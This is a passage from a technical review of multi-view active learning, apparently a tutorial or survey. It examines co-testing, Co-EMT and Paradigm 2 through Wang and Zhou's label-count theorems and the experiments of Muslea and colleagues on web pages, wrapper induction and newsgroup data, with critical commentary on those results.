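In the version of the algorithm that doesn't need the condition, a person labels both m contention points and (2^i − 1) · m random examples from the agreement region in round i.

| Round | Labels from contention points | Labels from the agreement region | Agreement region's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | m | m | 50% |
| 2 | m | 3m | 75% |
| 3 | m | 7m | 88% |
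| 5 | m | 31m | 97% |
| 7 | m | 127m | 99% |

The number of labels doubles each round so that the random sample from the agreement region is as large as the entire previous training set. Wang and Zhou argue that a classifier trained on that many random labels from the region will do no worse there than its predecessor. Standard bounds on error improve with more random labels, but an individual training run can still go badly, so the new classifier could still do worse, though this is unlikely.

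Wang and Zhou's total of about 1/ε labels doesn't depend on λ. Even if that total is right, it improves on the best one-view rates only when λ is below 1, meaning the noise is heavy. At λ = 1 the rates are the same, and at λ = 3 one view needs only about 1/ε^0.5 labels.

The 1/ε figure also doesn't follow from the theorem's formulas. Doubling the labels for s rounds takes about 2^s batches, which is proportional to 1/ε only if the error halves every round. The theorem guarantees a much slower decrease, by a factor of (5α + 8)/(6α + 8) every two rounds, and that factor is never below 5/6. With the theorem's number of rounds, 2^s is at least (1/(8ε))^7.6, which grows much faster than passive learning's 1/ε². The shorter count of rounds from the argument about h₊ and h₋ gives 1/ε if α is at least 4, so that contention points outnumber shared errors by at least four to one. For α = 1, it gives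 about 1/ε^2.4. Later theory doesn't seem to have revised these theorems. Wang and Zhou's 2017 paper analyzes views that are insufficient for the task, but for co-training, which doesn't query a person for labels.

Even in the favorable case where the error halves every round, most of the labels go to examples on which the views agree. Getting from the first batch to an error of 0.1% takes seven rounds and 255 batches of labels. One batch is the initial random sample, seven come from contention points, and 247 from the agreement region. Labeling only contention points saves those 247 batches, provided that non-degradation holds.

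## How well has it worked in experiments?

After its initial random sample, co-testing requests labels only for contention points, so experiments with it show what happens when nobody labels the agreement region. Most of the evidence comes from Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, who tested their own method between 2000 and 2006 on three classification tasks and a larger group of tasks in which a program learns to extract data from web pages.

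### Three classification tasks

For their 2006 study, Muslea and colleagues chose classification tasks whose features divide naturally into two strong views. The first is to recognize which images on web pages are advertisements. One view contains words from the image's caption, the address of its page and the address it links to. The other contains the image's length, width and aspect ratio, and whether it comes from the same server as the page.

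The second task uses Blum and Mitchell's course pages, with page text and link text as the views. The third comes from a machine translation system that turns Japanese discourse trees into English-like ones. A discourse tree shows how the parts of a text relate to each other. The system builds partial trees as it works through an input list. One view describes the current state of this process, and the other describes the original Japanese tree.

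| | Advertisements | Course pages | Discourse trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 3,279 | 1,042 | 11,193 |
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Features | 1,500 | 2,206 | 99 |
| Base learner | IB | Naive Bayes | MC4 |
| Random labels at the start | 150 | 6 | 110 |
| Questions per round | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Rounds | 40 | 175 | 100 |
| Labels at the end | 550 | 181 | 2,110 |

IB compares a new example with stored labeled ones, Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words, and MC4 builds decision trees. Muslea and colleagues picked the base learner for each task by testing every base learner in their software library on the data set and keeping the best. Someone with six labels couldn't choose this way. But all the methods used the same base learner on a given task, so the choice doesn't obviously favor co-testing. By the end of each run, the program had requested labels for about a fifth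 of the examples available for training.

All the baselines pooled the features of the two views. They included random sampling, uncertainty sampling, query-by-committee, Query-by-Bagging and Query-by-Boosting. The last two build a committee without having to draw hypotheses from the version space. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the labeled examples, while boosting trains each new member with extra weight on the examples that earlier members got wrong. Both methods request labels for the examples that divide the committee most evenly. These committees had only five members, because some experiments took more than 50 hours of processor time even at that size.

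### Results with equal numbers of labels

Co-testing reached the lowest error rate on all three tasks. Muslea and colleagues compared the methods at many points along the second half of each learning curve, using a t-test at 95% confidence. No baseline significantly beat co-testing at any of these points.

In the paper's table of these comparisons, the headings for course pages and discourse trees seem to be swapped. Results for uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee appear under discourse trees, but according to the text, neither method was run on that task. That column contains 91 comparisons, about half of the 175 rounds on course pages, and the other contains 49, about half of the 100 rounds on discourse trees. Muslea and colleagues also describe bagging's performance on course pages as poor, which fits the table only if the headings are switched.

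With that correction, co-testing was significantly better at the following numbers of points and tied at the rest:

| Baseline | Advertisements | Course pages | Discourse trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 19 of 19 | 70 of 91 | 49 of 49 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 17 of 19 | 89 of 91 | Not run |
| Query-by-committee | Not run | 31 of 91 | Not run |
| Query-by-Bagging | 1 of 19 | 85 of 91 | 21 of 49 |
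| Query-by-Boosting | 4 of 19 | 91 of 91 | 49 of 49 |

The result on course pages remains unclear. The paper reports that conservative co-testing beat the naive version at 28 points and tied with it at 21, but these add up to 49 comparisons, too few for that task.

Muslea and colleagues conclude that co-testing clearly outperformed every other method on every task, except bagging and boosting on advertisements. The corrected table supports a weaker conclusion. Query-by-committee tied with co-testing at about two thirds of the points on course pages, and bagging tied at more than half the points on discourse trees.

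There is also less evidence than the numbers of wins suggest. On course pages, the training sets at neighboring points differ by a single label, so the 91 comparisons largely repeat each other. They compare error rates at the same number of labels, so they don't show how many labels co-testing saved. They also don't test the exponential saving in Wang and Zhou's theorem, which would require measuring the error as it falls by several factors of ten. With 1,042 pages, the smallest nonzero error rate the test can measure is about 0.1%.

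Some of the baselines were weak. Muslea and colleagues call random sampling a strawman. Uncertainty sampling barely beat random sampling on advertisements, because IB's confidence estimates are extremely poor when there are few labels. We can therefore conclude little from co-testing's win there about uncertainty sampling with a more suitable learner. Muslea and colleagues also review methods that they don't test. One chooses the question expected to reduce future error the most, and another uses a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between classes, to roughly halve the version space with each question.

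The classification tests don't isolate the effect of choosing which examples to label, either, because co-testing also produces its final classifier differently from random sampling. On advertisements and discourse trees, for example, that classifier uses only the view with fewer mistakes, while the baselines use all the features. A cleaner control would train a classifier on each view from randomly chosen labeled examples and then choose between them in the same way. In a preliminary experiment, Muslea and colleagues ran the baselines on single views, and the results were either no better or not significantly better than with pooled features. This makes it less likely that co-testing did better simply because its final classifier used only one view.

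Co-testing did better against bagging in an earlier version of the advertisement test. In their 2000 paper, Muslea and colleagues started with 10 random labels instead of 150, used decision trees, and gave bagging and boosting 20 trees each. They also divided the advertisement features differently, putting the caption in the same view as the image's dimensions. Co-testing clearly beat both methods on advertisements and on discourse trees. Any of the differences in setup could explain why bagging roughly tied with co-testing in 2006. The 2000 charts show only the better of co-testing's two views, and a user couldn't tell which that was without a labeled test set. The baselines had a similar advantage, since the charts show their best results from either view or both together.

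### Label budgets on the course pages

For comparison, Muslea and colleagues also used the course pages to test two methods that learn from their own predictions, co-training and the related Co-EM, both with Naive Bayes. In Co-EM, the classifier for one view provisionally labels all the unlabeled examples, the classifier for the other view learns from those labels, and the two keep taking turns.

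| Method | Human labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-training or Co-EM, Naive Bayes | 12 | About 95% |
| Co-training or Co-EM, Naive Bayes | 180 | About 95% |
| Co-testing, Naive Bayes | Fewer than 40 | Below 95% |
| Co-testing, Naive Bayes | Up to 181 | 98% |
| Co-EM, support vector machine | 12 | 99% |

With Naive Bayes, the better method depends on the number of labels. With only 12 labeled pages, co-training or Co-EM is the better choice, though both also had 933 unlabeled pages to learn from. The 95% figure for co-training agrees with the 5.0% error that Blum and Mitchell had reported for 12 labels. With more than about 40 labels, co-testing catches up with the other two and then passes them, because they stop improving. Muslea and colleagues explain this pattern by the methods' goals. Co-training is meant to get as much as possible from a handful of labels, while co-testing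 is meant to learn the target concept perfectly.

The last row of the table weakens the case for co-testing. Muslea and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Brefeld and Scheffer reached 99% using Co-EM with a support vector machine, again with 12 labeled and 933 unlabeled pages. Muslea and colleagues couldn't run this combination because their software library had no support vector machine, but they concede that co-testing would be unlikely to converge even faster. Co-testing reached 98% with Naive Bayes, so that learner can exceed 95% when it gets the right labels, but changing the base learner made those labels unnecessary.

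The difference between 98% and 99% is too small to mean much. Each round of testing used about 104 pages, so the difference is one page per round, and the two teams ran separate experiments. The difference in the number of labels is much larger. In a fair comparison, co-testing would also use a support vector machine, and it might then need far fewer than 181 labels.

The remaining 2% of errors could be on contention points, where the views disagree, or errors that both views share. Muslea and colleagues report overall error rates, which don't separate the two. The experiment shows that accuracy kept rising without any labels chosen from the region where the views agree, but not how many mistakes were left there.

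### Learning to extract data from web pages

Co-testing's strongest results come from wrapper induction. The 2006 study used the 33 most difficult tasks from a collection by Nicholas Kushmerick, with STALKER as the base learner and the views from the earlier phone-number example. Each method started with two random labeled examples and requested labels for 18 more. Muslea and colleagues counted the tasks on which each method learned a rule that made no mistakes in 20-fold cross-validation, which tests on each twentieth of the data after training on the rest.

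| Method | Tasks with a perfect rule | After a single question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive co-testing | 30 | 11 |
| Naive co-testing | 28 | 4 |
| Query-by-Bagging | 12 | 0 |
| Random sampling | 7 | 0 |

Aggressive co-testing never needed more than seven questions on the 30 tasks it solved. Naive co-testing solved 28 tasks and needed at most six questions on 26 of them. No method learned a perfect rule for the remaining three of the 33 tasks, where one view was much less accurate than the other.

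The study's most informative comparison is between naive co-testing and random sampling, because the two programs differ only in which examples they select for labeling. Both learn a forward rule and a backward rule, and both output the one that made fewer mistakes on the labeled queries. The difference between 28 tasks and 7 therefore comes from the choice of queries. The classification tests couldn't isolate the effect of that choice.

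Aggressive co-testing also uses the weak view, both to choose questions and to settle conflicts in its final output, so some of its advantage over the naive version may come from the second use. Bagging was at a disadvantage because resampling a handful of labeled examples produces only a few distinct training sets, which leaves little disagreement within a committee. To make the comparison fairer, Muslea and colleagues ran bagging in each strong view and reported the better result.

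Rare layouts probably explain much of the difference, like the rare attribute value in the earlier committee example. If 2% of a site's pages have the item in an unusual place, a random sample of twenty pages has about a two-thirds chance of missing all of them. Co-testing can find such pages sooner because the forward and backward rules depend on different text and often disagree on them.

Muslea and colleagues also informally compare co-testing with WIEN, Kushmerick's own program for learning extraction rules. WIEN failed on 18 of the 33 tasks and needed 25 to 90 examples on each of the other 15. Both versions of co-testing learned perfect rules for those 15 from at most eight examples. The two studies divided their data differently. WIEN and STALKER also count labeled examples differently, so Muslea and colleagues had to convert WIEN's figures.

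The 2000 paper had already found a large improvement on ten extraction tasks. From 206 tasks, Muslea and colleagues selected the ten on which random examples had failed to give STALKER perfect rules of all three types it can learn. The types differ in whether the program reads forward or backward to find the start and the end of the item. Co-testing began with one random labeled example and asked nine questions. This table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks:

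| Rule for the start | Rule for the end | Random examples | Naive co-testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | Backward | 82.6% | 90.7% |
| Forward | Forward | 84.4% | 93.2% |
| Backward | Backward | 81.4% | 91.2% |

Co-testing removed roughly half the errors for each of the three types of rule. On four of the tasks, it learned perfect rules of every type, in some cases from only five or six questions. The only baseline was STALKER trained on random examples, because no other active learning method for wrapper induction existed at the time.

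Both experiments deliberately used difficult tasks, which leave the most room for improvement. When random examples already produce a perfect rule, better questions can only produce it sooner. The 33 tasks come from only 14 websites, with five from a single film site, so they are not 33 independent tests. The largest tasks have 751 examples, but some are very small, including one with 27, which leaves one or two per test round. The 2006 study reused the 33 tasks from a case study that Muslea and colleagues published in 2003, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

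### Free text and satellite images

Wang and Zhou tested the method on the course pages, but other groups mostly adapted it to new problems instead of repeating the original experiments. Those groups' results are therefore better evidence about whether using two views helps than about whether co-testing does.

Jones, Ghani and colleagues (2003), in *Active Learning for Information Extraction with Multiple View Feature Sets*, applied the idea to ordinary sentences, which lack the regular layout of web listings. Muslea and colleagues describe the method as a hybrid that alternates between co-testing and Co-EM. Jones (2005), in *Learning to Extract Entities from Labeled and Unlabeled Text*, used a noun phrase as one view and the words around it as the other. To decide whether "paris" in "hotel in paris" is a location, one classifier uses "paris" and the other uses "hotel in". In Jones's example,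 the probability of a location is only 0.5 given "paris", which could also be part of "paris hilton", but 0.9 given "hotel in". The noun phrase view isn't fully sufficient because a noun phrase alone is sometimes ambiguous.

Jones trained Co-EM on 4,160 company web pages, which contain about 200,000 pairs of a noun phrase and a context, starting from ten example words for each type of entity, such as country names for locations. Adding 500 random labeled examples brought no significant improvement. Either the program had already learned most of what it could from the ten words, or 500 labels out of 200,000 were too few to include many useful ones. Active learning could help a lot in the second case, but very little in the first. The starting words did affect the results. The original ten location words matched 669 instances in the text, while sets of ten random country names matched as few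 as two and led to worse results.

Two views can also help choose which examples to label without measuring disagreement. *Active Learning for Mention Detection* (Madnani, Jing and colleagues, 2009) compared ways of choosing sentences for a program that finds references to people, places and other entities. The best rule added up the confidence scores of two classifiers trained on different views. It matched random selection with less than half the labeled data. The sum doesn't depend on whether the classifiers agree, so the rule can select a sentence on which they do, which co-testing never does. The result supports using two views, but not limiting label requests to contention points.

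Other work uses hyperspectral images, which record each pixel's brightness in many narrow bands of wavelength. A program classifies the ground cover from these measurements, and each view is a group of bands. In *View Generation for Multiview Maximum Disagreement Based Active Learning*, Di and Crawford (2012) examined several ways of forming the groups. The method asks for labels on the pixels where the views disagree most.

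Measuring how much the views disagree matters more as the number of views grows. Suppose ten classifiers each mislabel 5% of the pixels, and their errors are independent. About 40% of the pixels then have at least one wrong label. Nearly all of these are contention points, but on most of them only one classifier is wrong. Di found the data highly redundant, so errors in different groups of bands are unlikely to be fully independent. Di says the disagreement measure keeps the set of contention points from becoming inflated and compensates for views that aren't sufficient.

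*Active learning for hyperspectral image classification*, a doctoral dissertation that Crawford supervised at Purdue University, tested this method and two others on images from two sensors, AVIRIS and Hyperion. All three classified pixels more accurately than both random sampling and a support vector machine that selects the pixels closest to its boundary for labeling. The comparison with the support vector machine is valuable because Muslea and colleagues didn't include one in their baselines. But the bands in each image come from the same sensor, so the experiments didn't test views as different as a web page's text and its links.

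Other researchers changed what the program asks for or how it starts. In *A survey of multi-view machine learning*, Sun describes a method by Yu and colleagues that chooses an example and a view together, so the program can request the example's missing description in that view instead of its label. Sun and Hardoon addressed cases where each category has only one labeled example, too few to train a useful classifier in each view. Their method uses canonical correlation analysis to find combinations of features that vary together across the two views, then uses those combinations to compare unlabeled examples with the labeled ones.

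### From separate features to deep networks

None of these experiments shows whether, for a deep neural network, choosing examples to label by disagreement between modalities, such as the picture and sound of a video, works better than choosing them at random. The advertisement task comes closest because it combines text with information about an image, but that information is only the image's dimensions and origin, not its pixels.

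There are practical reasons to expect different results with deep networks. Training a large network takes too long to repeat after every label, so a program would have to ask for labels in large batches. Contention points picked at random in the same round may all reveal the same mistake, which would waste most of the batch. Co-testing still beat random sampling in the discourse-tree experiment, which used batches of 20. But that experiment used one small decision tree per view, which is much faster to retrain than a large network.

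The baseline would also be stronger, because a single network can learn from both modalities together and use the sound when the picture is unclear. Co-testing has to train a separate classifier for each modality, and for many clips the sound alone may not contain enough information. The sound classifier would then make mistakes that no label could fix, as the link-text classifier did on the course pages, and the program would use many of its label requests on those clips.

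## What happens when the views are unequal, correlated or contradictory?

If one view is too weak for the task, as link text was on the course pages, it keeps producing contention points for as long as co-testing runs. Labeling these points does little to improve the stronger view's classifier, because it was usually right about them already.

The problem grows as the stronger view improves. This table assumes 1,000 pages, two classes, independent errors, and a link classifier that stays wrong on 20% of the pages no matter which labels it gets.

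| Page-text error rate | Pages where only the page text is wrong | Pages where only the link text is wrong | Chance that a contention point exposes a page-text mistake | Chance that a random page does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 10% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 199 | 2% | 0.5% |

In the last row, about 49 of every 50 questions concern link mistakes, but a contention point is still three to four times as likely as a random page to expose a page-text mistake. When errors are independent, some of this advantage remains as long as the link classifier, the weaker of the two, is right more than half the time. The advantage disappears if the link classifier also fails wherever the page-text classifier does, because every contention point is then a link mistake.

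Muslea and colleagues also use unequal views to explain why co-testing never learned a perfect rule on three of 33 wrapper tasks. Most of the contention points came from mistakes by the worse view, which couldn't have learned the correct rule even from all the available examples. In 2002, Muslea and colleagues gave figures for two such tasks. After 20 random examples, forward rules found 91% of the album titles on a music club's site, and backward rules found 37%. For organization names in an address directory, forward rules found 99% and backward rules found 72%.

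Aggressive co-testing had a final error rate of 4.2% on the organization names, compared with 1.4% for random sampling and zero for bagging with forward rules. The task has only 72 examples, so these rates correspond to about three mistakes, one mistake and none. The bagging result seems to conflict with the 2006 paper, which reports that no method learned a perfect rule on any of the three failed tasks. Aggressive co-testing may have lost some accuracy in its final step, where it settles conflicts between the two rules by checking the format of each string. Organization names have no fixed format, so a wrong string can pass that check as easily as the right one.

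### Views that fail together

Correlated views produce too few contention points, the unlabeled examples on which the views disagree. Pages for artificial intelligence courses tend to have links that mention artificial intelligence, and pages for theory courses tend to have links that mention theory. Muslea and colleagues call each such group of pages a clump. Two clumps per class are enough to break conditional independence, because a page's text then helps predict its links even when the label is known.

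Suppose there are 100 AI course pages and 100 theory course pages, and the text classifier and link classifier so far recognize only AI vocabulary. If page text and links always match, both classifiers miss all 100 theory pages, which gives 100 shared errors and no contention points among the course pages. If the same texts and links are paired at random, about 50 pages combine AI text with theory links, and another 50 combine theory text with AI links. These roughly 100 pages are contention points, and only about 50 shared errors remain. Each classifier misses half the course pages in both cases, but their disagreement reveals some of these errors only when the pairing is random.

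The error bound based on the disagreement rate therefore becomes unreliable when views are correlated. Abney extended the bound to weakly dependent views, but Muslea and colleagues point out that he defined weak dependence only theoretically, without explaining intuitively what it means in practice. A user can't easily tell whether a given pair of views qualifies.

Co-testing stops when it runs out of contention points, so correlated views can end the learning early. The proof that aggressive co-testing needs at most two questions per subgroup in the staff problem avoids this by assuming a learner that draws each threshold at random from its version space. If the two thresholds agree on everyone, the program draws again until they disagree about someone.

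Two questions are then enough because of the geometry. Muslea and colleagues draw each subgroup as a rectangle on a chart of salary against office number. The two thresholds divide the chart into quadrants, and all contention points lie in two opposite ones. A subgroup's most confident contradiction is always at one of two opposite corners of its rectangle. Labeling that corner and retraining removes all the subgroup's contention points on that side, and labeling the other corner removes the rest. The argument requires correct labels, subgroups that each belong to a single class, and a learner that can sample new thresholds. A learner that always produces the same classifier from the same labels cannot do this.

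### Disputes that only one view can learn from

Incompatible views contradict each other even after the classifier for each view has learned its best rule. Muslea and colleagues give the example of a link that reads "Advanced OS" but leads to John Doe's home page. The link text indicates a course, but the page text doesn't. If a person correctly labels the page as not a course, the page-text classifier learns nothing new. The label can also make the link classifier worse, because it has to treat "Advanced OS" as evidence against a course, although the same words elsewhere lead to the operating systems course.

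Views of unequal accuracy are always incompatible to some extent. With two classes, if the best rule in one view is wrong on 2% of the examples and the best rule in the other is wrong on 20%, the two rules give different labels to at least 18% of them. Equally accurate views can be just as incompatible. If each view's best rule is wrong on 10% of the examples and the errors don't overlap, the rules disagree on 20%. Choosing the better view at the end doesn't help in this case, because neither is good enough.

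### A controlled test with newsgroup postings

Correlation and incompatibility are hard to measure in real data, so Muslea and colleagues built 60 text-classification problems in which they could set both. They took 100 postings from each of 16 internet newsgroups and assigned eight newsgroups to each view. Each example paired two postings, one per view, from newsgroups assigned to the same class. A positive example might pair a posting about cars with one about motorcycles.

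The pairing rules controlled how correlated the views were. With one clump per class, any positive posting in one view could pair with any positive posting in the other. With two, computing postings paired only with computing postings, and postings about cars or sports only with each other. With four, each newsgroup had a single partner, such as baseball with hockey. To create incompatible examples, Muslea and colleagues swapped the second halves of positive and negative examples, affecting 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. Three levels of clumping and five of incompatibility gave 15 combinations, with four problems for each.

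Every problem had 800 examples and more than 10,000 features, with a little over 5,000 words in each view. All the methods used Naive Bayes and 40 human labels. Co-training, Co-EM and semi-supervised EM received labels for 40 random examples, plus 600 unlabeled examples. Co-testing started with labels for 10 random examples and selected the other 30 examples to be labeled. Semi-supervised EM (expectation maximization) works in a single view here. It estimates how likely each unlabeled example is to be positive, retrains on those estimates, and repeats.

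Co-testing did worst overall because it trained only on its 40 labeled examples. With so few labels and so many features, using the unlabeled examples helped more than choosing better examples to label. Co-training and Co-EM beat EM when each class had one clump, but EM beat both when each class had four. When the views are conditionally independent, what a classifier learns in one view spreads across the whole class in the other, but in clumped data it stays within the clump. All the methods got worse as the views became more incompatible.

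### Adding questions to Co-EM

Muslea and colleagues then combined co-testing with Co-EM in a method they called Co-EMT:

1. Run Co-EM for two iterations on the labeled and unlabeled examples, so that each view learns from the other's provisional labels.
2. Collect the contention points of the two resulting classifiers.
3. Choose one of them by the conservative rule, which favors nearly equal confidence.
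4. Get its label from a person, add it to the labeled set, and run Co-EM again.
5. After the last question, combine the two classifiers by a weighted vote.

Co-EMT also started with 10 random labels and asked 30 questions. It had the lowest average error rate in all 15 combinations, though some of the differences were not statistically significant:

| Compared with | Combinations where Co-EMT was significantly better | Where the difference was not significant |
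| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-testing | 15 of 15 | None |
| Co-training | 13 of 15 | One clump per class |
| EM | 12 of 15 | Four clumps, 20% to 40% incompatible |
| Co-EM | 10 of 15 | One clump per class |

Clumps hurt Co-EM badly but had almost no effect on Co-EMT, which is Co-EM with 30 of its 40 labels chosen by co-testing. Muslea and colleagues attribute this robustness to the way co-testing chooses which examples to label. If what is learned in one clump can't be applied to another, a label from each clump can make up for it, but random labels may miss some clumps.

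The comparison is good evidence that choosing the labels helped, but weaker evidence for contention points in particular, because Muslea and colleagues didn't try Co-EM with another way of choosing which examples to label, such as uncertainty sampling. They expected that other active learning methods would improve Co-EM too. They tested one combination of EM with query-by-committee in a single view, and it barely improved on EM.

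Their explanation of how Co-EMT copes with incompatible examples is less convincing. Ambiguous link text such as "Neural Nets" gives the link classifier low confidence, so the conservative rule picks such a page only if the page-text classifier's confidence is equally low. That is plausible for web pages, but in the 60 problems an incompatible example joins two ordinary postings, each of which may be clear in its own view. Both classifiers could then have high confidence, and the conservative rule could pick the example if those confidences were close, since it uses only the gap between them.

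Co-EMT also did best on two real tasks, with 65 human labels for the course pages and 100 for the advertisements. Muslea and colleagues redefined the advertisement views for this test. One view contained words describing the image, and the other contained words from the addresses of related pages.

| Method | Error on course pages | Error on advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-EMT | 4.0% | 5.8% |
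| Conservative co-testing | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Co-EM | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Co-training | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| EM | 5.3% | 8.6% |

The differences between Co-EMT and the other algorithms were all statistically significant, except the one with co-testing on the course pages. With these larger numbers of labels, co-testing on its own no longer came last.

### Letting a confident view answer

Co-EMT has a person label every example it selects. Wang and Zhou (2008) describe a method, Paradigm 2, that lets a confident classifier label some of them. Each classifier outputs a number between −1 and 1, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the confidence. The program draws a random contention point and checks the first view's classifier. If its confidence is above a threshold, its label goes into the training set. Otherwise the program checks the second view's classifier in the same way, and it asks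 a person only if neither is confident enough.

If the data are α-expanding, the program leaves the remaining questions unasked. Otherwise, it draws random examples from the agreement region, again accepts any label from a confident classifier, and uses the remaining questions to ask a person about the rest. Wang and Zhou expect this to reduce shared errors, though it can do so directly only where neither classifier is confident.

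Their Theorem 3 gives a condition under which the machine labels are always right. For any two rules f and g in a view, let d(f, g) be the share of examples to which they give different labels. The theorem assumes that there are constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every example x,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ L₁ · d(f, g) · ‖x‖ and ‖x‖ ≤ L₂.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector x. In words, two rules that seldom give different labels must also produce nearly the same number on every example. The first batch of random labels is large enough to reduce each classifier's error rate to 1/(16L₁L₂) or α/16, whichever is smaller. Each classifier's output is then within 1/16 of the true rule's output on every example. If a classifier's output is above 1/16 or below −1/16, the true rule's output must have the same sign, so the classifier's label is correct. The program can therefore use 1/16 as its threshold.

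This assumption is demanding. A rule f and the rule f/2 always give the same label, so d is zero, but their outputs differ. Any class that contains both, such as the class of all linear functions, violates the condition. The same happens with two thresholds on either side of a gap in the data.

The larger first batch can also add more human labels than the machine labels save. Take the earlier example with α = 1, VC dimension 10, a 5% chance of failure and a target error of 0.1%, for which the theorem for ordinary multi-view active learning gave a total of about 24,000 labels. If L₁L₂ is 10, the first batch of Paradigm 2 alone takes about 35,000. The size of that batch barely depends on the target error, so Paradigm 2 could still need fewer human labels in total at lower target errors. In each later round, a person labels at most as many examples as in the ordinary method, but the theorem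 doesn't quantify the reduction.

If confident classifiers are always right, two of them can never contradict each other. Aggressive co-testing selects examples where they do, treating these as the most useful to label. When the assumption fails and such contradictions occur, Paradigm 2 accepts the first view's label without asking an annotator.

### The course-page test

Wang and Zhou compared the two methods on Blum and Mitchell's 1,051 web pages. They set aside a quarter of the pages for testing, started with 10 positive and 30 negative labels, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Both methods used support vector machines and queried two labels per round. Ordinary multi-view active learning queried two contention points chosen at random.

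The tested version of Paradigm 2 had no confidence threshold. It added the two classifiers' outputs and requested a label for the example with the sum closest to zero in each of two groups, the contention points and the agreement region. On a contention point the outputs have opposite signs, so a sum near zero means nearly equal confidence, as in conservative co-testing. In the agreement region, it means that both classifiers have low confidence. The program also automatically labeled the example with the largest absolute sum in each group.

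Ordinary multi-view active learning generally did better than random sampling, with some fluctuation. Paradigm 2 did better than both, and its lead grew with the number of questions. Wang and Zhou attribute this growth to the machine labels, which should become more useful as the classifiers improve. But Paradigm 2 also chose its questions by confidence and drew half of them from the agreement region. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, so any of them could have produced the lead.

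### When the confident label is wrong

An experiment with co-training gives some idea of how often confident machine labels are wrong when no theorem guarantees their accuracy. In *Using Ensemble Decisions and Active Selection to Improve Low-Cost Labeling for Multi-View Data*, Rebbapragada and Wagstaff (2011) tested co-training on signals from a pulsar, a star whose radio pulses reach Earth at regular intervals. The task was to tell pulses from background, with four radio telescopes supplying the four views. Training started with one example of each class and ran for 500 rounds, in which each classifier shared its most confident labels with the others.

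| Base learner | Correct labels in the final training set |
| --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 94% |
| Logistic regression | 92% |
| Nearest neighbor | 82% |

Adding machine labels lowered the nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy on test data from 90% to 78%. This classifier copies the label of the single closest training example, so no other example can outweigh a wrong label. The other three learners improved despite some wrong labels, but they could still fail on other tasks. Rebbapragada and Wagstaff point out that Naive Bayes, the most reliable learner here, had failed in Pierce and Cardie's earlier work on finding noun phrases, where co-training's accuracy rose and then declined as bad labels accumulated.

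Rebbapragada and Wagstaff also tried accepting a label only when all the other classifiers consulted agreed on it. This produced more reliable labels and, for the three learners they compared, which excluded Naive Bayes, the best accuracy of the low-cost methods. It also left many examples unlabeled, so the nearest-neighbor training set ended with an average of 446 examples instead of 1,002. In a network of nine classifiers, where unanimity is rarer, a majority vote worked better.

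Requiring all the classifiers to agree filters out mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all share. Rebbapragada and Wagstaff's argument for combining votes assumes that the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated. Paradigm 2 is less protected against mistakes on contention points, because it accepts one classifier's label even though the other disagrees.

### Predicting whether two views are fit for use

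A user could avoid unsuitable views by running both a single-view and a multi-view method and comparing them, but each would need its own set of labels, which could double the labeling. Muslea and colleagues instead proposed view validation, which uses past tasks to predict whether a pair of views is suitable for a new task. It is useful for work such as wrapper induction, where the same two views serve many separate tasks.

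For each past task, the program records whether a multi-view method beat a single-view one. It also trains a classifier in each view from a few labels and measures up to seven quantities: how often the two classifiers agree on unlabeled examples, the smaller training error, the larger training error, the difference between them, and the same three figures for the classifiers' complexity. The program then trains a decision tree on these measurements to predict which tasks suit multi-view learning. For a new task, the user needs only enough labels to train the two classifiers, which is six for each wrapper task and 70 for each newsgroup problem.

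| | Wrapper tasks | Newsgroup problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 33 | 60 |
| Tasks with unsuitable views | 6 | 40 |
| Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | 82% | 67% |
| View validation, trained on a third of the tasks | 90% | 90% |
| View validation, trained on two thirds | 92% | 92% |

The improvement on the wrapper tasks is modest because most of them had suitable views anyway. It is larger on the newsgroup problems, but these all come from the same 16 newsgroups, so the past tasks resemble the new ones unusually closely. For these problems, Muslea and colleagues also defined views as suitable if co-training beat EM when using them. The prediction is therefore about suitability for co-training, and the Co-EMT results suggest that asking for labels can make some of the rejected views usable.

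In one of the trees for the newsgroup problems, nearly every decision depended on how often the classifiers agreed. The tree approved the views if the classifiers agreed on more than 62% of the unlabeled examples and rejected them at 59% or less. Muslea and colleagues designed view validation to detect incompatible views, and low agreement is a reasonable sign of incompatibility. But high agreement can also come from correlation. Two copies of the same view would agree on every example, so this tree would approve them.

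## Can several AI models stand in for several views?

Most data sets don't come with two natural views, so researchers have tried to create them. The simplest way is to divide a single set of features in two. In their 2000 paper, Muslea and colleagues tried this on four small data sets: Lenses, Soybean-Small, Iris and Vote. On all but Iris, they put the first half of the features in one view and the second half in the other. On Iris, which has only four features, one half gave 72% accuracy and the other 94%, so they chose a different division that gave 94% and 95%, a correction that someone with few labels couldn't have made.

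Co-testing started with five random labels and requested one more at a time. It outperformed Query-by-Boosting on all four data sets and Query-by-Bagging on three. On the fourth, Vote, Query-by-Bagging reached the same final accuracy with fewer requests. Muslea and colleagues found these results surprising because the views were arbitrary. They suggested that dividing the features helps because it makes the two classifiers differ, and that any committee with enough variation might do as well. If so, several models could replace several views, though variation among models helps only if they make different mistakes.

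Dividing the features at random works best when the data contain many clues to the label. Suppose that any one of k features is enough to determine the label, and a coin flip assigns each feature to a view. Both views then receive at least one of these features with probability 1 − 2^(1−k), which is 50% for two such features, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. Wang and Zhou cite Nigam and Ghani's similar finding that co-training can work with divided features when many of them are redundant.

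Even a lucky division of a page's words into two groups doesn't provide separate evidence, because the same person usually writes both groups, unlike a page's text and the links to it. An author who describes a reading group in words typical of a course can mislead both classifiers at once.

### Different learners on the same features

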